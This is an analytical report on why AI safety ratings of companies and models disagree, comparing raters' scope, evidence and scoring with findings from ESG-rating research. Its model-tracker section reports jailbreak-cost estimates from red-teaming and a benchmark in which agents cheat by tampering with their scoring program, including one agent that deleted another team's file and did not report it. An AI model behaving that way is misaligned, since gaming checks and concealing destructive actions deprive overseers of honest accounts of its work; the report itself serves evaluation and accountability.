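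Some of this may reflect changes in the index rather than in the companies. The panel went from six experts to eight and then seven, and the number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 to 37. Letter grades also add a little noise. OpenAI's score fell by just 0.03 between the last two editions, but the Future of Life Institute's summary table lowered its grade from C+ to C. The results chapter of the same document still gives it a C+.

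SaferAI's ranking has also changed. In October 2024, DeepMind had twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. By July 2025, DeepMind was behind both Meta and OpenAI. TIME reported that Meta had risen from 14% to 22% and xAI from 0% to 18%, and that a more detailed method accounted for some of the differences between the two rounds.

The next table compares more recent ratings and adds the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The index's column ranks the five companies only against each other. The SaferAI scores come from Stelling and colleagues, who assessed Anthropic's framework before the company replaced it in February 2026, so the scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update.

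| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 3rd |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 2nd |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 4th |
| xAI | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 5th |

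The institute now ranks Meta ahead of xAI, which brings its rank correlation with each of the other three raters to 0.90. AI Lab Watch and the transparency index rank the companies in the same order, and the ranking by Stelling and colleagues has a correlation of 0.70 with both. These ratings are up to a year apart, so they are less reliable for comparing raters than the July 2025 set. The institute's rankings of the five companies in July 2025 and July 2026 also have a correlation of 0.90, so a year's delay can change the order as much as switching raters.

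Anthropic ranks first among these five companies in every column, but IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all scored higher on the transparency index, IBM with 95 out of 100. G42 had the third-highest score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, at 24%. None of the other three raters in the table covers these companies, so the table can't show whether raters disagree about them.

### Why a gap between leaders and laggards raises correlations

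Suppose two raters agree that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are the top three and that Meta and xAI are the bottom two, but each orders the companies within those groups at random. Their rank correlation will average 0.75, slightly more than the 0.73 among the real raters in July 2025. Even if one rater reverses the other's order within each group, the correlation will be 0.50.

Adding a company that clearly trails the others has a similar effect. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch both rated DeepSeek below the five other companies. Including it raises their rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.89, although they still disagree about the order of OpenAI and DeepMind and the order of Meta and xAI.

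A larger comparison makes the problem clearer. The institute's July 2026 edition and the transparency index have eight companies in common:

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Wan and colleagues | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |

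The squared differences add up to 18, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79. Most of this apparent agreement comes from both raters having the same top three companies. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.20.

That line may well be real, because Gray Swan's tests of models, which do not depend on what companies publish about their policies, also found large differences. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fared worst. If some companies really are far ahead, the high correlations are not a mistake, but they are a poor guide to closer comparisons. The raters would all give the same advice to someone choosing between Anthropic and xAI, but they would disagree about OpenAI and DeepMind.

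### How much evidence the raters share

AI safety raters rely partly on the same evidence and partly on evidence they gather separately. Agreement between them is therefore more convincing than if they had all used the same evidence, but less convincing than if each had gathered its own.

For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's assessment of companies' frameworks as the evidence for its safety frameworks category. AI Lab Watch supplied the record of companies' technical safety research, one of four indicators in the existential safety category. The current harms category included two benchmarks from Stanford CRFM, which also runs the transparency index, and results from a competition on Gray Swan's platform. The institute disclosed all of this, and its newsletter covered SaferAI's ratings in the same issue as its own.

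In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence it supplied, but the institute's own panel did all the scoring. The institute also kept using AI Lab Watch's list of research, adding newer work and companies that the list had not covered.

An expert panel is sensible to use existing research rather than repeat it. But if SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both its own rating and the institute's, and look like agreement. The two ratings are therefore not fully independent. The 1.5% calculated earlier assumes that all three raters worked independently, so it makes their agreement look more impressive than it is.

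A rough check suggests that the borrowed material did not determine the order in July 2025. Without the safety frameworks and existential safety categories, the institute's letter grades in the other four, converted to numbers, average 3.10 for Anthropic, 2.43 for OpenAI, 2.00 for DeepMind, 1.33 for xAI and 1.00 for Meta. The order is the same as before, so the rank correlations with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch do not change.

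All these raters rely heavily on what the companies publish, and the check cannot remove this deeper overlap. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true and that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value and note that a company with strong internal practices but little documentation could score too low. If a company exaggerates, or does good work without writing about it, every rater that reads its documents can make the same error.

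AI Lab Watch and the transparency index put the five companies in the same order, although AI Lab Watch is about preventing extreme risks and the index is about disclosure, including how much water a company used to train its model. Companies that disclose more may also be safer. Alternatively, AI Lab Watch may be able to give credit only for what companies disclose, in which case it partly measures disclosure too. Five companies are far too few to tell these explanations apart.

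### Why nobody can yet divide up the causes

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement among ESG raters into scope, measurement and weight. Doing the same for AI safety raters would be useful, but there are several obstacles.

The method needs many more companies than categories. Berg and colleagues estimated the weights from 924 companies. AI Lab Watch alone has seven categories, and with only five companies to match, many different sets of weights could fit equally well, with no way to tell which was right.

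AI safety raters publish some of their weights but, as with ESG raters, each rater's weights apply only to its own categories. Comparing the three raters would require regrouping their indicators into shared categories. The institute has no indicator scores to regroup, because its experts grade whole categories.

Even with complete data, an estimate of how much of the divergence comes from scope could depend mostly on how the three raters treated one company, DeepMind. DeepMind accounts for 70% of the sum of squared differences between SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's standardised company scores from July 2025. Its share is 62% for the institute and AI Lab Watch, and 46% for the institute and SaferAI.

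Combining several years of ratings would add data points but few new companies. Anthropic was much the same in December 2025 as in July 2025, so its second score adds little independent information.

Ratings of models offer a better chance of a proper statistical comparison. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis each cover more than 50 models and may soon have enough of them in common. Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample would be smaller than the number of shared models, though still much larger than five.

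For companies, the remaining option is to take the disagreements one at a time and compare what the raters cover, how they score it and how they combine the scores. A note on the AI Lab Watch scorecard supports this approach. In it, Stein-Perlman says the scores and weights are largely judgement calls and adds, "I endorse the words more than the numbers".

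## What each rating counts as safety

The raters disagree most about DeepMind, possibly because they looked at different things. Such differences in scope account for 38% of the divergence among ESG raters. The AI safety raters' published indicators show what each one covers.

### What the raters cover

In this table, "promises" means the rater considers only what a company's safety framework commits it to do. "Disclosure" means the rater considers only whether the company publishes the information.

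| Subject | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Stein-Perlman | Wan and colleagues | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the safety framework | Yes | Yes | In part | No | No | No | No |
| The company's tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Promises | Yes | Disclosure | No | No | No |
| Governance | Yes | Promises | No | Disclosure | No | No | No |
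| Disclosure | Yes | Promises | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model behaviour in the rater's or others' tests | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present harms | Yes | No | No | Disclosure | No | In part | In part |
| Military use | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Existential risk | Yes | Promises | Yes | No | No | In part | No |

Only the Future of Life Institute covers every row. It divides its 37 indicators like this:

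| Category | Indicators | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, watermarks, safety incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks, monitoring of models used inside the company, safety research, support for outside researchers |
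| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

An overall grade can hide large differences between these categories. In July 2026, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms and Meta got a D-, but Meta did at least as well as both in the other five categories. A rater that covered only current harms would have ranked Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai above Meta.

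The institute's index is the broadest, but it does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. AI Lab Watch had a category for security against the most capable state hackers, but Stein-Perlman found so little evidence of preparation that no company scored above 5%.

SaferAI's 65 indicators cover only what a company's framework says about catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for practices that a company had described elsewhere. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search for dangers without a fixed list, but it could score for the practice only by committing to it in its framework. They also did not deduct points for broken commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results, and they still scored the commitment as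 written. They note that a company could score well for setting danger thresholds even if the thresholds were too high to be useful.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the least in common with the others. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired its training data, including what it paid for licensed data and what instructions it gave the people who produced new data. Nine cover computing power, energy and environmental effects. Other indicators cover what happens after release, such as how people use the model and how it affects the economy. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, usage and impact, topics that the other raters barely cover.

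A company earns a point on that index for disclosing a fact, whether or not the fact is reassuring. This helps explain how IBM could score 95 while the best-known American developers finished in the middle. IBM's score means that outsiders can learn a great deal about how it builds its models, but not that those models are harder to misuse.

Two raters can also use the same word for different subjects. Three of the Future of Life Institute's four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. SaferAI's governance category covers who makes decisions about risk, whether anyone audits them and what the board oversees. The institute covers those subjects too, but under safety frameworks. Readers would therefore learn little about whether the raters agree by comparing the two governance scores.

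### Why Meta scored above Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues, or 21% in its July 2025 scorecard. Reversing the order of two companies sounds like a direct contradiction, but SaferAI's scores by category show how narrow Meta's lead was:

| SaferAI category | Meta | Google DeepMind | Meta's lead |
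|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 1 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 6 |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | −7 |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% | 3 |

The four leads add up to 3 points, and each category counts for a quarter, so Meta's overall lead over DeepMind is about 0.75 points. A slightly different score in any one category could have erased it. The raters disagree mainly about the size of the gap. SaferAI considered the two companies about equal, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind four times Meta's score.

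Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the steps each would require. It also has more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also count safety research and model cards.

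AI Lab Watch rated companies on planning, which SaferAI left out. This category covered whether a company was preparing for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon and for safety to prove difficult. On planning, Stein-Perlman gave DeepMind 26%, the highest score of any company, and Meta 0%.

The Future of Life Institute's grades offer a rough check on the explanation, because the institute covers both frameworks and the subjects that SaferAI excludes. If scope is the main cause, DeepMind's lead over Meta should be smaller for frameworks than elsewhere. In July 2026, it was:

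| Institute category | Google DeepMind | Meta | DeepMind's lead in grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C | C- | 0.3 |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | 0.4 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D | F | 1.0 |
| Current harms | C | D- | 1.3 |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | 1.4 |

This supports SaferAI's account, but scope can't explain all of the disagreement, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's own indicators for frameworks and still put DeepMind slightly ahead. They may have read newer versions, since both companies had updated their frameworks, or they may have judged similar text differently. SaferAI's low marks for discretionary wording are also a scoring decision, and another rater could read the same sentence without marking it down for the word "may".

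Meta's lead also had a different source a year earlier. In July 2025, SaferAI scored Meta 33% and DeepMind 17% on risk identification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025). That category made up a quarter of the overall score, so the 16-point gap gave Meta a 4-point advantage. Meta led by only 2 points overall, so DeepMind must have been ahead on the other three categories combined. In the later assessment, Meta was still ahead, but mainly because of risk analysis, and the gap in risk identification had shrunk to one point.

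### When a rater changes its own scope

A rater's new scores can differ from its earlier ones because it has changed what it covers. SaferAI narrowed its ratings to frameworks, so DeepMind's large output of research no longer counted. This helps explain why DeepMind went from twice Meta's score in 2024 to slightly below Meta's. The two sets of scores don't show that DeepMind became less safe.

Stelling and colleagues describe the change as giving up breadth for rigour. Now that SaferAI has settled on frameworks, they intend to keep the method fixed so later scores are comparable.

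The Future of Life Institute has instead broadened its index. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) already covered both immediate harms and catastrophic risks. In 2026, the institute added two indicators to its current harms category. One covers serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded. The other covers military use, including what a company supplies to armed forces and what limits it sets.

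The incidents indicator covered events that benchmarks do not measure. Reviewers cited lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. The institute said such harms lowered the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks. It still considers the category incomplete, because effects on education or on people's ability to think independently are hard to measure or to trace to one company.

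The military indicator affected companies less evenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, while xAI promised to supply armed forces "without ideological constraints". But Future of Life Institute reviewers explicitly considered military work only for Anthropic. They criticised its work for the Pentagon and a reported link to a strike on a school, while acknowledging its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic still got the best grade in the category, a B-.

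The institute's experts choose their own weights, so a subject the index covers can still have almost no effect on a particular score.

In 2025 the transparency index added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37. Some of the drop reflects the revised indicators, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding facts they had once published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Comparing a single item that both editions cover is more reliable than comparing total scores.

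### What the model trackers test

FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis all test models, but a model can do well on one tracker and badly on another even when both trackers are right.

FAR.AI tried to defeat the safeguards of four models by sending them several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field tested, or $24 in cybersecurity alone.

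These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and it describes the leaderboard as a floor that cannot certify any model as secure.

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark tests whether agents cheat when no attacker is involved, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

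Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is one reason to treat this kind of cheating as a safety problem rather than just poor workmanship. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes that research and gives several of the cheating rates below.

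| Developer | Cost to defeat safeguards (FAR.AI, July 2026) | Runs in which the agent cheated (Gray Swan, December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: more than $14,000 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: more than $14,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: less than $300 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: $58 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

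Both trackers put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and xAI, but they disagree on whether Google or xAI is last. On Gray Swan's benchmark, that depends on which Google model is compared. Grok 4.7 cheated far more than Gemini 4 Neon but less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference that a single score for "Google" would hide. The trackers also tested different versions of every developer's models, months apart, so the table can't separate the effect of scope from that of newer models.

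The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, a security company's research group, rank Grok 4.7 third for security, while Gray Swan found that it cheated in about half of runs, the second-worst result among 20 models. A model may be good at resisting hostile users and still take improper shortcuts when working for its own user. F5 Labs' ranking is harder to reconcile with FAR.AI's, which rated Grok 4.5 the weakest of four on much the same subject. xAI may have improved its safeguards between versions, or the two raters may have tested them differently.

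Even within one tracker, the size of the gap between two models can depend on the benchmark. According to Gray Swan, Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often with Neon (5.7% against 1.4%), and single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded about twice as often (6.2% against 2.9%).

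Artificial Analysis's Safety Index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and also counts answers to the harmless ones, so it could rank models differently from a test of safeguards alone. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 95% and answers 95%. The safeguards test would favour the first model, but the Safety Index could favour the second.

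The Artificial Analysis index covers a narrow set of harms, in areas such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety and mass-casualty weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also left out data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It plans to add these subjects later.

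Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis agree closely on what the risks are but differ in which ones they score. Gray Swan helped with the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published alongside the index, and its own tracker uses nearly the same five headings for general risks: security, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. But Gray Swan already publishes results on subjects that Artificial Analysis has postponed. It gave Gemini 4 Hydrogen 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering users).

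### Whether different coverage is disagreement

Stelling and colleagues say that their ratings and those of other organisations "complement rather than contradict each other", because they measure different aspects of safety. Berg and colleagues took a similar view of differences in what ESG ratings cover.

This works well when readers have different needs. A company choosing an agent to manage its files would want to know how often the agent cheats. A regulator may care more about the exact wording of a framework, because California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For that purpose, DeepMind's use of "may" is a weakness, however much safety research the company publishes.

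Military use raises questions similar to those that divided ethical investors. Someone who objects to arms sales will want a rating that counts them, while someone who considers national defence legitimate may see no reason to mark a company down. More evidence about the company would not settle their disagreement.

The argument works less well for Meta and DeepMind. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both tried to judge how companies manage catastrophic risk, so their readers probably wanted to know much the same thing. They differed over which evidence to use. If "management of catastrophic risk" is a single category, as it would be under Berg and colleagues' approach, both raters covered it, and much of the gap between their scores is measurement divergence. That part of the gap is scope divergence only if "written commitments" and "research and planning" are separate categories.

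Whichever label is right, the underlying question is whether written commitments or research and plans better predict how a company will behave when a model turns out to be dangerous. That question is factual, so two raters who answer it differently can't both be right, even if neither has made a mistake in scoring.

People may disagree about how likely existential catastrophes are and how much to prioritise preventing them over reducing present harms. The Future of Life Institute gives existential risk its own category, while acknowledging that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. It also credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company that considers such a ban unnecessary would regard this as a test of its politics. Axios' *AI companies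 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

Removing the existential safety category would raise the grades of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta without changing their order. Their letter grades average 2.80, 2.26, 2.14 and 1.26 across the other five categories, compared with 2.55, 2.10, 1.95 and 1.05 across all six. Critics who think the institute worries too much about existential risk could therefore reject its low grades but still accept its ranking of these four.

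Differences in scope cause the most trouble when readers cannot see them. The Future of Life Institute's "AI Safety Index" and Artificial Analysis's "Safety Index" have similar names, but the main thing they have in common is testing how models respond to harmful requests. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, states the limits of its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* more explicitly. It says that a good grade means lower risk than a set of reference models on the hazards tested, and does not mean that a model is free of risk.

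## Why raters score the same practice differently

Raters who cover the same subject can still give it different scores. This is called measurement divergence, and it accounts for 56% of the disagreement among ESG raters. It can come from the evidence raters choose, how they fill gaps in that evidence, or the people doing the scoring.

### Different evidence for the same subject

ESG raters use very different numbers of indicators to measure the same subject. Berg and colleagues counted 21 indicators for supply chains at Sustainalytics but only three each at S&P Global and MSCI. For labour practices, Refinitiv had 16 and S&P Global had one. When a category score is the average of its indicators, one bad result determines the whole score at a rater with one indicator but only a sixteenth of it at a rater with 16.

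AI raters also look for different things under the same heading. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. One of its 30 indicators is external red-teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangers. A company gets the point if its own documents show that this happened.

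Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute applied a stricter standard to the same practice in December 2025. They objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI restrict what outside testers can publish before a release, and that DeepMind pays its testers. A company could therefore meet the White House indicator and still be criticized by the institute's reviewers.

The two raters also treated Meta's record on child safety differently. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Their rule was to credit constructive steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted them. The institute's reviewers later took into account a jury finding against Meta over children's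 safety.

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published and excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis, so no jury finding, whatever its date, could have lowered Meta's score. They considered this rule fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The institute uses news reports because they can reveal practices that companies have not disclosed. Both rules are defensible, but they favour different companies.

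### The rater effect

Suppose two raters score a company on water use, labour practices and corruption. If one rater scores it higher on water and lower on labour, the differences look like noise and partly cancel out. If that rater scores it a point higher on all three, its general opinion of the company may be influencing every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Berg and colleagues call it the rater effect.

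To detect it, they used simple averages to predict the scores in the categories that the raters share. They first used one average per company, then checked how much the prediction improved when each rater had its own average for that company. They repeated the test after allowing for the company's strengths and weaknesses in each category.

| What the prediction uses | Variation it accounts for |
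|---|---|
| The company's average | 22% |
| The same, plus each rater's own average for the company | 38% |
| The company's average in each category | 47% |
| The same, plus each rater's own average for the company | 62% |

Knowing which rater produced the score adds 16 percentage points in the first comparison and 15 in the second. Some of this gain is automatic, because extra averages improve the fit a little even when they carry no information. If the test used the ten categories that all six raters cover, chance would add roughly 5 to 7 points. The true effect is then probably closer to 10 points, which is still large for something unrelated to the category being scored.

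A further test, run on each rater separately, measured how many categories it takes to reproduce the overall ratings. The number should be large if a rater judges every category on its own merits. At S&P Global, 10% of the categories accounted for 75% of the variation in the rating. The links between categories were weakest at KLD and MSCI. This test is less convincing than the comparison across raters, because well-run companies may really do well in most categories.

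Berg and colleagues suggest several possible causes but did not establish which are responsible. Many raters may assign analysts by company instead of by subject, so that one analyst's view of a company affects all its scores. Some raters also refuse to give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question on their questionnaire blank, however well it performs. A company that ignores the questionnaire would then score badly on every indicator, but only with that rater. Raters may also have financial reasons to favour certain companies, a possibility the researchers leave to future work.

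The rater effect makes it harder to fix disagreement by averaging. An investor who combines several raters' scores hopes their errors are random and will cancel out. If a rater's errors all lean the same way for a given company, adding more of that rater's indicators does not remove the bias, and some of it can remain in the combined score.

SaferAI's scores allow a rough check for the same problem in AI ratings. One researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment for all twelve companies, and another scored risk governance. If the scorer's opinion of each company affected the scores, the first three categories should correlate more with one another than with governance. They do so slightly, with an average correlation of 0.67 among the three and 0.53 between them and governance.

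That is weak evidence. Identifying and analysing risks are closely related tasks, so a company that does one well should often do the other well, and the correlation between those two categories is 0.91. The next highest correlation, 0.75, is between risk treatment and governance, and different people scored those two categories. The later review of all the scores may also have removed some bias.

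The institute's index seems more exposed to the influence of a company's general reputation, because the same expert can grade a company in several categories. Anthropic had the highest score in every category in December 2025. It may have deserved that, or a good general reputation may have helped it in categories where the companies were close. A researcher would need each expert's grades to tell which.

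### When more disclosure means more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG raters disagree more about companies that disclose more, even though disclosure would seem to leave raters less to guess. They compared ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, which gave them 30,700 observations, counting each company once per year. They measured disclosure with a score that Bloomberg calculates for each company every year.

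The raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, even after the researchers controlled for size, profitability, industry and several other characteristics. When a company began to disclose more, the raters' scores for it also tended to move apart. Disclosure also helped predict which observations were in the tenth with the widest disagreement.

Companies usually choose how much to disclose, so it is hard to tell whether disclosure causes disagreement. A scandal, for example, could both prompt a company to publish more and divide the raters. The researchers therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure mandatory at different times. They compared the change in disagreement about the affected companies with the change for companies that faced no new rule, and found that disagreement rose more for the affected companies. The version published in 2022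 kept the main result, according to the American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*.

Christensen and colleagues think the finding arises because raters who have no information follow similar rules of thumb, and so arrive at similar scores. If most companies in an industry report on something and one does not, raters assume the worst about that company. If hardly any companies report on it, raters assume the company is average.

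Suppose a company publishes nothing about workplace injuries, and two raters both enter the industry average of 50. The next year it publishes its injury rates for both years. One rater gives it 70 because its rate is below the industry's, and the other gives it 40 because the rate has risen since the year before. The raters had agreed only because both used the industry average in place of missing data, so their agreement was not evidence that the score was accurate.

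Disclosure has the opposite effect on credit ratings. Christensen and colleagues cite research showing that credit raters disagree more about opaque companies and less about those with readable reports. Credit raters can use new information to better predict default, while ESG raters often don't agree on what a good result looks like.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi's findings support this explanation. In a summary for investors, they report that raters disagreed less about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of women it employs. Disclosure also increased disagreement about outcomes more than disagreement about inputs. They warn that raters may respond by concentrating on policies, which are easier to agree on but may change nothing.

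The 2019 draft found that environmental and social ratings drove the link between disclosure and disagreement, and attributed this to a broader consensus on what good governance is. But Berg and colleagues found that raters agreed least on governance, which makes such a consensus hard to believe. Disclosure may still widen disagreement less on governance than on environmental and social issues.

Among AI raters, the link between disclosure and disagreement is unclear. Of the five companies that all the company and document raters cover, the Foundation Model Transparency Index ranked Anthropic highest for disclosure, followed by DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The three July 2025 ratings differed most over DeepMind, followed by OpenAI, Meta, xAI and then Anthropic. Leaving out Anthropic, raters disagreed more about the companies that disclosed more. But they disagreed least about Anthropic,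 which disclosed the most, and across all five companies the rank correlation between disclosure and disagreement is zero.

### The same safety frameworks, scored twice

The best test of measurement divergence would have two raters score the same documents on the same indicators. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI come close. For the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked its panel to grade companies' safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators. The institute credits SaferAI with analyzing the frameworks in one passage, but states in another that the index used SaferAI's indicators and the panel did all the scoring.

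The table compares the panel's grades with the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for SaferAI. The scales differ, so the table also shows where each company falls between xAI, which scored lowest of the five on both, and Anthropic, which scored highest.

| Company | Panel's grade for frameworks | Position from xAI (0%) to Anthropic (100%) | SaferAI's score | Position from xAI (0%) to Anthropic (100%) |
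|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.65) | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.55) | 91% | 33% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.45) | 83% | 20% | 22% |
| Meta | D+ (1.62) | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| xAI | D+ (1.50) | 0% | 16% | 0% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of DeepMind and Meta, giving a rank correlation of 0.90. But the panel put DeepMind in a leading group of three, just behind Anthropic and OpenAI, while SaferAI put it with Meta and xAI. The correlation between the scores is lower, at 0.79. With both sets of scores measured in standard deviations, DeepMind alone accounts for about three quarters of the squared differences between them.

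Timing could explain some of this. The panel graded between 10 and 20 November 2025, using evidence up to 8 November. Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's framework from May 2025 and finished before February 2026. But both groups seem to have read a similar version of DeepMind's framework. A panel reviewer praised DeepMind for adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Stelling and colleagues also found that DeepMind covered manipulation, and that it was the only company to cover all four types of risk they suggest.

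The raters therefore noticed the same strength but valued it differently. SaferAI gave DeepMind 43% for the range of risks it covers, behind only OpenAI's 63%. But that was one of 65 items, and DeepMind got 12% for risk governance, a category that makes up a quarter of the total. The panel's experts had no set formula and could decide how much a wide range of risks should count. Some of the apparent measurement divergence is therefore a difference in how much weight raters give the items that make up a score.

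The experts also had no common rule for scoring the discretionary phrases that led SaferAI to deduct points from DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues deduct points for such phrases because a framework should let outsiders know in advance what a company will do. An expert who trusts DeepMind to use its discretion well could deduct nothing.

The two raters also measure companies against different ideals. SaferAI's indicators come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. A company that matched its best competitor on each indicator would still score only 54%, so 34% from SaferAI and a C+ from the panel can describe the same framework. Readers can compare how the two ratings rank companies, but not the levels of the scores.

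The panel later moved closer to SaferAI's assessment. Its scores for DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks were 0.83 grade points apart in December 2025 but only about 0.3 apart in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute also advised DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, arrange independent audits and make clear who can halt a release. SaferAI had found a well-documented executive risk officer only at Anthropic. By July 2026, however, DeepMind and Meta had revised their frameworks, two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, so the shift may not reflect SaferAI's influence.

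### How raters score silence

A framework may not mention a practice because the company does not follow it, or because nobody wrote it down. Raters have to put something in the box either way. Suppose a company scores 60% on three indicators and has published nothing on a fourth:

| Treatment of the missing indicator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 45% |
| Fill in an industry average of 20% | 50% |
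| Leave it out | 60% |

The difference of 15 points comes entirely from the rater's rule. For comparison, SaferAI's scores for Anthropic and xAI are 18 points apart.

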